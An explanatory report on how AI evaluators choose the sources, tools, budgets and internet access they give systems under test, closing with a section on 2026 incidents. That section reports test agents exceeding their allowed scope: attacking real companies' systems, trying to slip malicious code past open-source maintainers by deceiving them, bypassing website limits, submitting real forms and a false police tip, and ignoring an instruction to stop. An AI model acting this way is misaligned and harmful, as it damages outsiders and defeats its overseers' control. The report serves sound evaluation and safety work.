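# Evaluating AI systems by the information they can access and use

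## What does it mean for an AI system to have access to information?

An AI system has access to a piece of information when it can take it in while it works, for instance by reading a file, running a search, receiving a sensor signal or asking a person a question. The system's abilities and test scores depend on this access as well as on what it learned in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, Google DeepMind's results page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports that the model scored 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with web search and a tool for running code. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 40.0% to 53.1%. Google's model scores higher without tools but lower with them, so comparing the two on this exam requires first deciding what information they can access.

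### Models, systems, evaluations and audits

An AI system is a trained model together with its instructions, tools, memory and document stores. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found the usual definitions muddled, and proposed a narrow one, in which a *model* consists of its trained parameters (the numbers, mostly called weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A *system* contains one or more models, an interface to the outside, and whatever else the developer has attached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

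Sun and colleagues also use this boundary to classify information. They place training data within the scope of the model, because it shaped the weights, and anything the system retrieves while running within the scope of the system. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, also falls outside the model.

Researchers disagree about whether a model by itself counts as a system. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues treat a bare model as a special case of a system, one with no other parts, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sun and colleagues argue that a model by itself cannot be a system because it takes nothing in from an environment and changes nothing in it. On their view, even a test "of the model" is a test of some system, if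 a very plain one, because someone always has to send the model its questions and collect its answers.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system being tested (its name, version and architecture) from its operational context, which includes its tools, its settings and the amount of text or number of queries it may use. Access to information belongs mostly to the context, so a score quoted with only the model's name doesn't show what information the system could access.

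An *audit* is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures, and Bengio and colleagues allow for both internal and independent auditors. Sharkey and colleagues also count evaluations as audits, reasoning that AI safety has few settled standards for an auditor to check against. The two activities still differ. An evaluator might report that a system answered 74 out of 100 questions, whereas an auditor would want to know whether the tested system was the one the company sells, with the same connections. The tested system differs from the one sold often enough that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision), records whether a developer's safety evaluations covered the agent or only the model inside it.

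### How information reaches a system

Some information is in the model before the task begins. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge. Training embeds it in the weights, where it can be incomplete or go out of date and is expensive to correct. A user or an evaluator can supply other information in the prompt. A system with tools can also fetch information from a search engine, a database or a file. What a tool returns enters the model's input much as the prompt does, but with a search tool the system has to find the information instead of receiving what the evaluator has already found.

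Inference is the least visible way for a system to access information, because it yields facts that are not in any source. For example, a system that can read a firm's headcount and average salary can calculate the firm's total wage bill. An evaluator who only lists the documents the system can read would miss this.

How well a model uses one source of information is a poor guide to how well it uses another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models separately on recall from training, search, answering from a supplied document, and questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% on recall and 63.9% on search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Each test uses different questions, so the difference between Claude's two scores does not measure how much search helped. But both models answered the same questions within each test, and a buyer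 who compared only their recall scores would have chosen the model that was worse at search.

### Affordances and three kinds of capability

Sharkey and colleagues provide terms for describing what a system could do if its environment were different. A system's *affordances* are the resources and opportunities for action in its environment, such as an internet connection, a code interpreter, a robot arm, or a person who reads its output. Access to information is one kind of affordance. They use this concept to define three sets of possible behaviour.

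- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it has a way of getting them. Their example is a trained system in cold storage. Nobody has loaded it, so it cannot chat with anyone and cannot bring about its own loading, but it remains absolutely capable of working as a chatbot.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system can do right now, with the affordances it currently has. A system may be absolutely capable of browsing the web and yet, with no internet access, not contextually capable of it.
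- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it stands. A model such as GPT-4, in their example, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse, it can find a calculator online, and the addition comes within reach.

Let C, R and A be the contextual, reachable and absolute sets, where C ⊆ R ⊆ A. Giving a system new affordances enlarges C, and often R, but doesn't change A. If the system could have obtained a new tool anyway, providing it only adds to C some behaviours that were already in R. Training can have the opposite effect. While a model trains on a fixed body of text, it can only predict the next batch, so C and R stay tiny even though A may be growing fast.

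R can be much larger than C. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal. If it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, then its reachable capabilities already include what it would be able to do online. A formal definition has to specify how long "eventually" can be, and how many steps or how much money the system can use.

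Documents are hard to classify under this scheme. Sharkey and colleagues count a retrieval database, a store from which the system looks up passages, as part of the system itself. Adding a technical manual to the database therefore makes a slightly different system, with different absolute capabilities. If the same manual is on a website that the system can open, it is an affordance, which by definition doesn't change absolute capabilities. The system may end up able to do much the same things either way. The distinction matters less for testing than for arguments about a system's capabilities. Readers can learn little from a developer's claim that an update left absolute capabilities unchanged until they know whether the new documents count as part of the system or as an affordance.

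A successful test proves that a behaviour belongs to A, but a failed test proves much less, because a different prompt or an additional tool might have produced a success. Sharkey and colleagues therefore warn against overstating what behavioural tests alone can guarantee. They also distinguish capability from *propensity*, the tendency to do one thing rather than another. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write something offensive may still be able to write it.

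### Having access and using it

An AI system may have access to a source without using it. It may never open the folder that contains the source, or it may find the source and fail to connect it with the task. Evaluators cannot tell from a final score whether the system used the source, failed to see its relevance, never found it, or had no access to it.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between whether an agent sees information and whether it acts on it. They planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), then recorded whether the solution ever appeared in the agent's input and whether the agent did anything with it, such as opening the file. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs and interacted with it in 37–50%.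 The gap was much wider on AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and calendars. In 97.54% of runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.53% of runs.

The planted answers therefore did little to raise scores. With them, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld. An evaluator who saw only the AppWorld scores might wrongly conclude that the solutions had been hard to find.

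The setup around the model also mattered. With a larger reasoning budget, gpt-oss-120b's rate of interaction on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, adding a dedicated editing tool improved the success rate and made agents less likely to interact with a solution they had found. Whether a model uses what it finds therefore can't be determined without specifying its setup. The study covers only gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of a Cohere model, and stronger agents may well use more of what they find. Its measures also don't distinguish agents that failed to see the file's relevance from those that avoided it because using it looked like cheating.

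Using a source can make answers worse. *KScope* (2025), a study of nine language models on four sets of questions, found that supporting context made consistently correct answers more common on every set, but in some cases the added text confused the models and led them to guess. Wrong documents do more damage. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on questions it answers correctly from memory. It got 86–94% of them right with accurate documents in the prompt and 20–32% with inaccurate ones. Models can also fail in the opposite way, and Augenstein notes that they often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training.

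### Intended, stated and actual access

A system's *intended access* is what evaluators decide it should be able to reach in a test. Its *stated access* is what they tell it about its sources, and its *actual access* is what it can in fact reach. In a straightforward test the three are the same, but they can differ for ordinary reasons.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately make the access a system has differ from the access its instructions describe. For example, they may leave a database unmentioned to see whether the system finds it. More often the difference is accidental. The instructions may be copied from an earlier test and name a tool that is no longer available, the search service may be temporarily down, or a list of blocked pages may omit a second copy of one of them. Actual access can therefore be narrower or broader than the evaluators intended. During external testing of Anthropic's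 Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

Stated access can affect a system's behavior separately from actual access. A system told that it is offline may never try the connection it has, and its low score then reflects that instruction. Actual access depends on the test environment, and the evaluators' plan is only weak evidence of it, so they have to check the environment itself.

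### One model, three tests

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model handles company accounts. She writes a hundred questions about an invented food wholesaler, Marlow & Pike, such as "By how much did operating profit change between 2024 and 2025?" She then runs the same model on the questions three times.

With no sources, the model gets 8 right. This is the closest she can get to a score for the model alone, and it mostly measures whether Marlow & Pike appeared in the training data. Cheng and colleagues guard against this in their recall test by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer, so the facts are probably in the models' training data. She can't assume the same of a small wholesaler's accounts. Some of the 8 may also be lucky guesses, since a guess about whether profit rose or fell has about a 50% chance of being right. The score doesn't show whether the model can read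 a balance sheet.

Next she gives it a folder with the annual reports, and it gets 74. The weights have not changed. The run shows that the model can read accounts and do the arithmetic when it has the pages, which the first run could not show. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, answering these questions is now a contextual capability. But the 74 measures the model together with the folder and whatever software picks pages out of it, so she has to sort the 26 misses by cause. If the software never passed on the right page, the fault lies in the system around the model. If the page arrived and the model confused thousands with millions, the model is at fault. And if the folder contained an early draft of the accounts, the model may have correctly read a figure that was wrong.

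When web search replaces the folder, the system scores 61. The published accounts are online, but the system has to find them, and it may use the previous year's report or one from a firm with a similar name. The model is no worse at accounts than it was an hour earlier. The score is for the model using one search engine on one day, and the same test next month could give a different score even if the model hasn't changed.

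She could learn more about the model by swapping in another one and keeping the folder fixed, or learn what the sources contribute by keeping the model and removing one document, which is called *ablation*. Before doing either, she should check what was actually in the folder. She meant it to hold the annual reports, and the prompt described it that way. If a colleague had also saved the marking sheet there, some of the 74 may be *solution contamination*, answers that the system copied when it should have worked them out. She could check the record of which files the system opened to see whether it had read the sheet.

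## How do evaluators choose which sources and tools to provide?

Evaluators choose sources and tools based on the claim that the test is meant to support. One model scored 8, 74 and 61 on the questions about Marlow & Pike, and which score matters depends on what the evaluator wanted to find out. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators decide on a test's purpose before they develop or run it, because the purpose shapes every later decision.

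### Four claims, four access lists

Most tests support one of four claims, and each needs different access.

| Claim | Whose situation the test copies | What the system gets |
|---|---|---|
| The system does this job well in ordinary use | A typical user | The product's own tools, connections, limits and safeguards |
| A capable misuser could get at most this much from it | The best-equipped person the evaluator worries about | Every source and tool that person could add, a large budget, and often no safeguards |
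| The model can do this unaided | Nobody's | The question, plus any material the question is about |
| Model A is better at this than model B | Any, if it is the same for both | The same sources, rules and limits for each model |

An evaluator who turns off every tool to keep things simple is testing the third claim, perhaps without realizing it. Testing even that claim requires providing some information. For example, a test of whether a system can read a balance sheet has to include a balance sheet.

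Comparisons are harder than the table suggests, because identical conditions can favour one model. NAAIMES separates how evaluators score answers, which should always be the same, from how they get answers out of the model, which may need adjusting. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, runs agents in two *scaffolds*, the software that passes a model its tools and results and keeps it working. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, while Triframe proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. In preliminary measurements, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Triframe. Evaluators could give both models ReAct to support a claim about how they perform in that scaffold, or give each its better scaffold to support a claim about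 the best that each can do.

With either choice, the information available should be the same across the evaluations being compared. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setup, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. Evaluators should also fix the access list before they see any scores, because choosing it afterward raises the same suspicion as choosing benchmarks afterward. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in 2026, it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

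### From the claim to the list

Suppose the finance director of Marlow & Pike wants to know whether an AI assistant can answer her clerks' questions about the accounts. Her question is about ordinary use, so the evaluator starts by defining the user as a clerk who knows some bookkeeping, has no skill at writing prompts, and has about ten minutes for each question.

For a claim about misuse, an evaluator would name a specific threat, since "a hacker" is too vague. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists three ways in which malicious actors differ: their skill at getting more out of a model, their knowledge of the field, and the computing power they can pay for. The evaluator would therefore need separate lists of sources and tools for a lone amateur and a well-funded group.

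Next she lists what the clerk would have, such as the annual reports and the accounting software. She could easily forget the colleague at the next desk, who knows that the company changed its financial year in 2023. In its guidelines on *elicitation* (getting a system's best performance), METR (2024) warns that people who try a task to set a human baseline may rely on information that narrows down the possible answers and that the agent cannot get.

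The third step is to decide which of these things the system gets. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing about preventing loss of control over AI systems, advise deployers to ask whether each affordance is necessary for the task, and then to restrict what the system may do with it. The assistant might be allowed to read the ledger but not change it. If the company will restrict the assistant in this way, the test should too. This advice doesn't apply to claims about misuse, because a misuser has no reason to withhold a useful tool.

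She then writes down what is forbidden, such as the marking sheet and an auditor's memo that already answers half the questions. CAISI recommends that the instructions state every rule evaluators intend to enforce and no others. Evaluators also have to enforce those rules. If violations are rare, they can find and discard the affected runs afterwards. If violations are common, CAISI suggests adding a check to the scoring that marks those runs as failures.

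Finally, she checks that someone can still solve the task, ideally by having a person try it with exactly the sources on the list. METR's guidelines describe several ways a task can accidentally become impossible: a file is missing or corrupted, a free online service has closed, a website blocks visitors that behave like bots, or the *sandbox*, the sealed environment in which the agent works, is stricter than intended. METR calls the resulting failures spurious and tells evaluators to fix them and run the task again, or even to count the run as a success. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult concept, still count in the score.

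METR wrote these guidelines to measure what a model could do after moderate improvement, so they need changing to test other claims. For instance, METR classes a refusal on ethical grounds as spurious because a small amount of extra training would probably remove it. But the clerk can't retrain the assistant, so a test of ordinary use should count a refusal to discuss salaries as a failure.

### CAISI's rules for internet access

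A system with too little access looks less capable than it is, as happened in the Marlow & Pike run without sources. Too much access can change what the test measures. If a system asked to repair software can find the published repair, the test measures whether it can find that repair, and a high score is little evidence that it can repair software itself.

The setting a test imitates determines how much information is too much. CAISI judges solution contamination partly by what would be available in that setting. A published analysis of a software flaw would therefore be legitimate in a test of what an attacker could do with everything on the web, but it would reveal the answer in a test of whether the model can work out the attack itself.

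In late 2025 CAISI searched its past test transcripts for cheating, found some, and looked at how models had been using the internet in general. The most common use was installing software packages. In cybersecurity tests, models also consulted documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages and, in cryptography challenges, FactorDB, a public database of numbers already broken into their factors. A human contestant would do the same. CAISI then adopted two policies:

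- Coding tests run fully offline.
- Cybersecurity tests allow package installation and a list of approved domains.

Evaluators make different choices about internet access because they weigh its legitimate uses against the risk of leaks. CAISI originally allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages a task needed. If an evaluator installs those packages beforehand, the connection offers little except a way to find the published fix. In cybersecurity, the legitimate uses are more varied and harder to predict, so cutting the connection would remove some of the ability that the test is meant to measure.

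Both policies have drawbacks. Programmers routinely look things up, so an offline coding score is weaker evidence about ordinary use than about skill. An approved list can leave out useful sources that nobody thought to include. CAISI drew on observed model behaviour, so a stronger model might have a good reason to visit a site that no earlier model tried. CAISI plans to keep monitoring attempted internet use for this reason. In January 2026, CAISI opened draft guidance for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and Executive Gov reports that the draft treats internet access as a particularly important decision.

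### Rewriting the CVE-Bench rule

In CVE-Bench, an agent gets a description of a publicly known software vulnerability (a CVE, after the catalogue that lists them) and must exploit it to cause a specified effect on a test server. CAISI's original instructions restricted the agent to the information, files and machines provided. An agent that tried to look online for public exploits or more details of the vulnerability would fail.

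This rule was broader than CAISI wanted. It forbade models from downloading a program's source code to study it, which human vulnerability researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable for a model too. An obedient model would have worked without the code while a less obedient one downloaded it, so obedience would have accounted for part of any difference between their scores.

Under the new rule, the agent "may download and inspect the source code for the target software." The rule bans additional information about the vulnerability, such as detailed analyses or exploit code, whether the agent finds it on the internet or through any other tool. The restriction now depends on what the information is about, rather than on whether the evaluators supplied it.

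CAISI also required the agent to cause the effect by exploiting the described vulnerability, so bringing the server down in some other way counts as a failure. The earlier instructions had omitted this requirement. Similarly, CAISI's instructions for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, had not prohibited models from looking up published solutions.

More precise rules also made the transcripts easier to check. CAISI's automated transcript reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it was given the updated prompts. Some ambiguity remains, because the new rule permits downloading source code but forbids descriptions of the flaw. Source code often comes with release notes, and those for a later version may describe the flaw and its fix. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which version of the code the agent may open.

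### Budgets as a form of access

A source is of little use to a system that runs out of searches, working memory or total computation before it reaches the relevant page. Limits on these resources therefore belong on the access list, although evaluators usually record them as technical settings.

The simplest choice is how many queries to allow. One METR task limits how many times the agent can query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, used most of its queries in an automated script that mistakenly didn't print the results, so it got no information from them. With unlimited queries, the mistake would have made almost no difference.

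Context length limits how much text a model can take in at once. When long runs exceed that limit, many scaffolds use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes. The system may then lose a figure from a report it read in the first hour unless the summary mentions it. METR's guidelines list overly terse summaries among the causes of failure.

Evaluators usually count the overall budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which most people who might misuse a model could easily afford.

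The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures this by how long a skilled person would need for the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The smaller budget cuts off long tasks first, so evaluators miss the successes that matter most for judging the risk of serious attacks.

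A larger budget doesn't help on every benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using one scaffold and budgets far above the usual ones. Averaged across models, the gains from going beyond the typical published budget varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens, upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
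|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which helps explain the small gains on them. The usual budget for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is small, but all six models levelled off within it. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, with standard deviations or errors nearly as large as the averages, so the averages are a poor guide to any single model.

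McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and told them either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. This feedback is a source of information, and whether evaluators should provide it depends on the claim being tested. Someone attacking a server can often see whether the attack worked, but someone asking a hard question about ancient history usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so a test with feedback would make the model look more useful to that person than it is.

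Even the score without feedback is lenient, because a run counts as a success if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Choosing the right answer is also a problem when several copies of an agent attempt a task in parallel. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, found that the benefit of parallel attempts was limited because agents could produce a good answer but fail to choose it from among the others. A score that counts the best of ten attempts therefore reflects what users would get only if they can tell which one is best.

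Evaluators differ on how to decide when a budget is large enough. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with shrinking returns, so waiting for a complete plateau could be very expensive. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes using *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a claim about what is economical, but it can be too low for a claim about the most a misuser could achieve, because a rich attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

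METR (2026) adds that agents, like people, should ideally know their budget and how their work will be scored, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. That means the stated budget should match the actual one. METR also says nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

### Testing at the ceiling or as deployed

Evaluators disagree about whether safety tests should measure the most a system can do with the best available help (its *ceiling*) or what it does in the form people will use.

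METR's 2024 guidelines give three reasons for testing near the ceiling. Someone may modify the model, for example after its developer releases the weights or someone steals them. If the product is popular, many users will try many prompts and tools, and some will find better ones than the evaluator did. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from an evaluator who actively tries to bring the ability out. AISI adds that as the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford today.

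Ceiling tests need conditions that ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold (METR, 2026). AISI has run cybersecurity tests with unrestricted internet access and safeguards switched off. Some of those runs led to unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI stressed that the public doesn't use the models under such conditions.

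One reason to test AI systems as deployed is that laboratory scores have been poor predictors of real-world performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes medical models that did well on benchmarks but gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that a system's safety depends on who is using it and for what purpose, which tests of isolated prompts and responses leave out. Capability scores have a similar problem. METR (2026) found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

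A deployed system may also have access that no ceiling test includes, so it can exceed the measured "ceiling". An evaluator can provide the open web and 50 million tokens and still leave out a customer's email, calendar and personnel files. A system with modest tools and access to that information could do harm that a much better-equipped system in a sandbox could not.

A product's scaffold doesn't necessarily let a model do more than a simpler one would. METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own simpler scaffolds and found no significant difference in the length of tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Codex is designed for people who check in on its work, and the test had no such person to provide information or corrections. The result is good evidence that METR's scaffolds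 don't badly understate what these models can do alone, but much weaker evidence about what a programmer and Codex can do together.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the restrictions on a system will last. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, users may remove its safeguards and tool limits within days, so only a test near the ceiling of its abilities is informative about the risk. A hospital that buys a locked-down assistant and controls every connection will learn more by testing that assistant with its own staff and records. For a powerful model that the developer keeps on its own servers, the ceiling test should come first, because underestimating a dangerous ability is usually the worse mistake and because connections and limits are easy to change after release.

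An evaluator who can test a system both with full access and as deployed should use the same tasks in each test. If the system completes 60% of them with full access and 15% as deployed, the 45-point difference roughly measures how much the developer relies on restricting the system's sources and tools.

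## Should a test include the live internet?

A test usually should not include the live internet. Since the summer of 2026, AISI and Anthropic have both required a specific reason before connecting a cybersecurity test to it. Before then, tests of the most capable models often had an open connection, and evaluators had sensible reasons for it.

### Why evaluators left the connection open

Real attackers can use the internet, so a test of what an attacker could do with a model seemed to need internet access too. The *Incident Report* (August 2026) gives this as one purpose of AISI's open internet connection. AISI also wanted agents to download the tools a task required. CAISI had found that installing software was the most common use of the internet in its tests.

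Other tasks depend on information or services that exist only online. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to work out where a photograph was taken and turned to a local government's property map, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes another case, in which a model was using a scientific analysis tool hosted by a university. Neither service is easy to copy into a sandbox.

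AISI also allowed open access partly out of habit. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### AISI's cyber exercise

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent might, for example, have to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

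Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but these fractions are poor estimates of how often each model would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Evaluators normally treat each run as a fresh attempt, but a live connection can let one run change what the next one finds.

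AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Other agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed, so the prompt explains only part of what happened. AISI had not told the agents not to use the connection against outsiders, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, but its security team noticed unusual data transfers through general monitoring, then stopped the runs within about an hour.

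No agent broke out of its sandbox. The agents had the internet access AISI intended them to have, but AISI had set no limits on what they could do with it.

AISI now treats internet access as something that "must be actively justified rather than a default." It is giving its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check more carefully that each task can be solved by the intended route. METR's guidelines already recommended checking that tasks are solvable to keep scores accurate, and AISI's experience suggests that this also protects people outside the test.

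### When stated and actual access differ

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents began with a mistake about access. Anthropic found them by searching its own cybersecurity transcripts after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets.

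The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a fictional target to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Neither company knew about the error until Anthropic's review in July, although the first of the three incidents happened in April.

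The models had been told they were offline, but they found the internet connection, and the false statement affected how they interpreted what they found online. Cybersecurity exercises often contain realistic companies and websites, so a model told it is offline has some reason to think that a real website is part of the exercise. In one incident, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website, and in four runs of that exercise, the model attacked the real company.

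The mismatch also makes a score hard to interpret. Anthropic's affected runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If a model spends much of that time on a stranger's systems and fails the challenge, its failure is weak evidence about whether it could have solved the challenge as designed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that evaluators write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access." If someone misconfigures a machine and leaves it connected, the second wording is false, but the first still instructs the model not to use the connection. Anthropic also wants every prompt to name the permitted targets and actions.

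In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful but forbidden resources within reach. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to go beyond them. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newer Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2. The tests ran without the products' usual safeguards, so these rates don't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour.

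### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly observed that the models in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents seemed to stay focused on their assigned tests, with no sign of independent goals. If the models had simply believed what they were told, correcting the prompt and closing the internet connection would fix most of the problem.

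In September, Anthropic concluded that it had put this too strongly. Its July account relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the real internet a simulation. After further experiments, it identified two faults in the models themselves. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

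Anthropic had read the models' reasoning more closely and used *resampling*, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed what it had seen, and watched whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from its run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The false statement about access therefore doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

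Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might well have stopped it.

The third model, an internal research model, stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign. But in most resampled runs the model continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. This is a good reason not to judge a model's caution from one transcript.

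Given these results, accurate prompts are worthwhile but not sufficient. Anthropic still thinks that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the incidents, including a fourth, from January 2026, that it found later and that had the same cause.

### Anthropic's October restriction

Under Anthropic's August rules, cybersecurity tests run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

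In October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations generally, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had extended its review beyond cybersecurity and found models submitting real forms and getting around restrictions on websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The Tribune reports that Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

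Several cases arose from ordinary tasks. One model was asked to complete a practice copy of a government form. According to Mint, the copy several times failed to load or was closed by mistake, and the model found the official site and submitted the real form instead. Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting destructive content but didn't mention forms. Clearer instructions would not have prevented every case, because Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it.

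A live internet connection carries risks outside hacking exercises too. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. The October cases were far milder, but they occurred without any instruction to attack.

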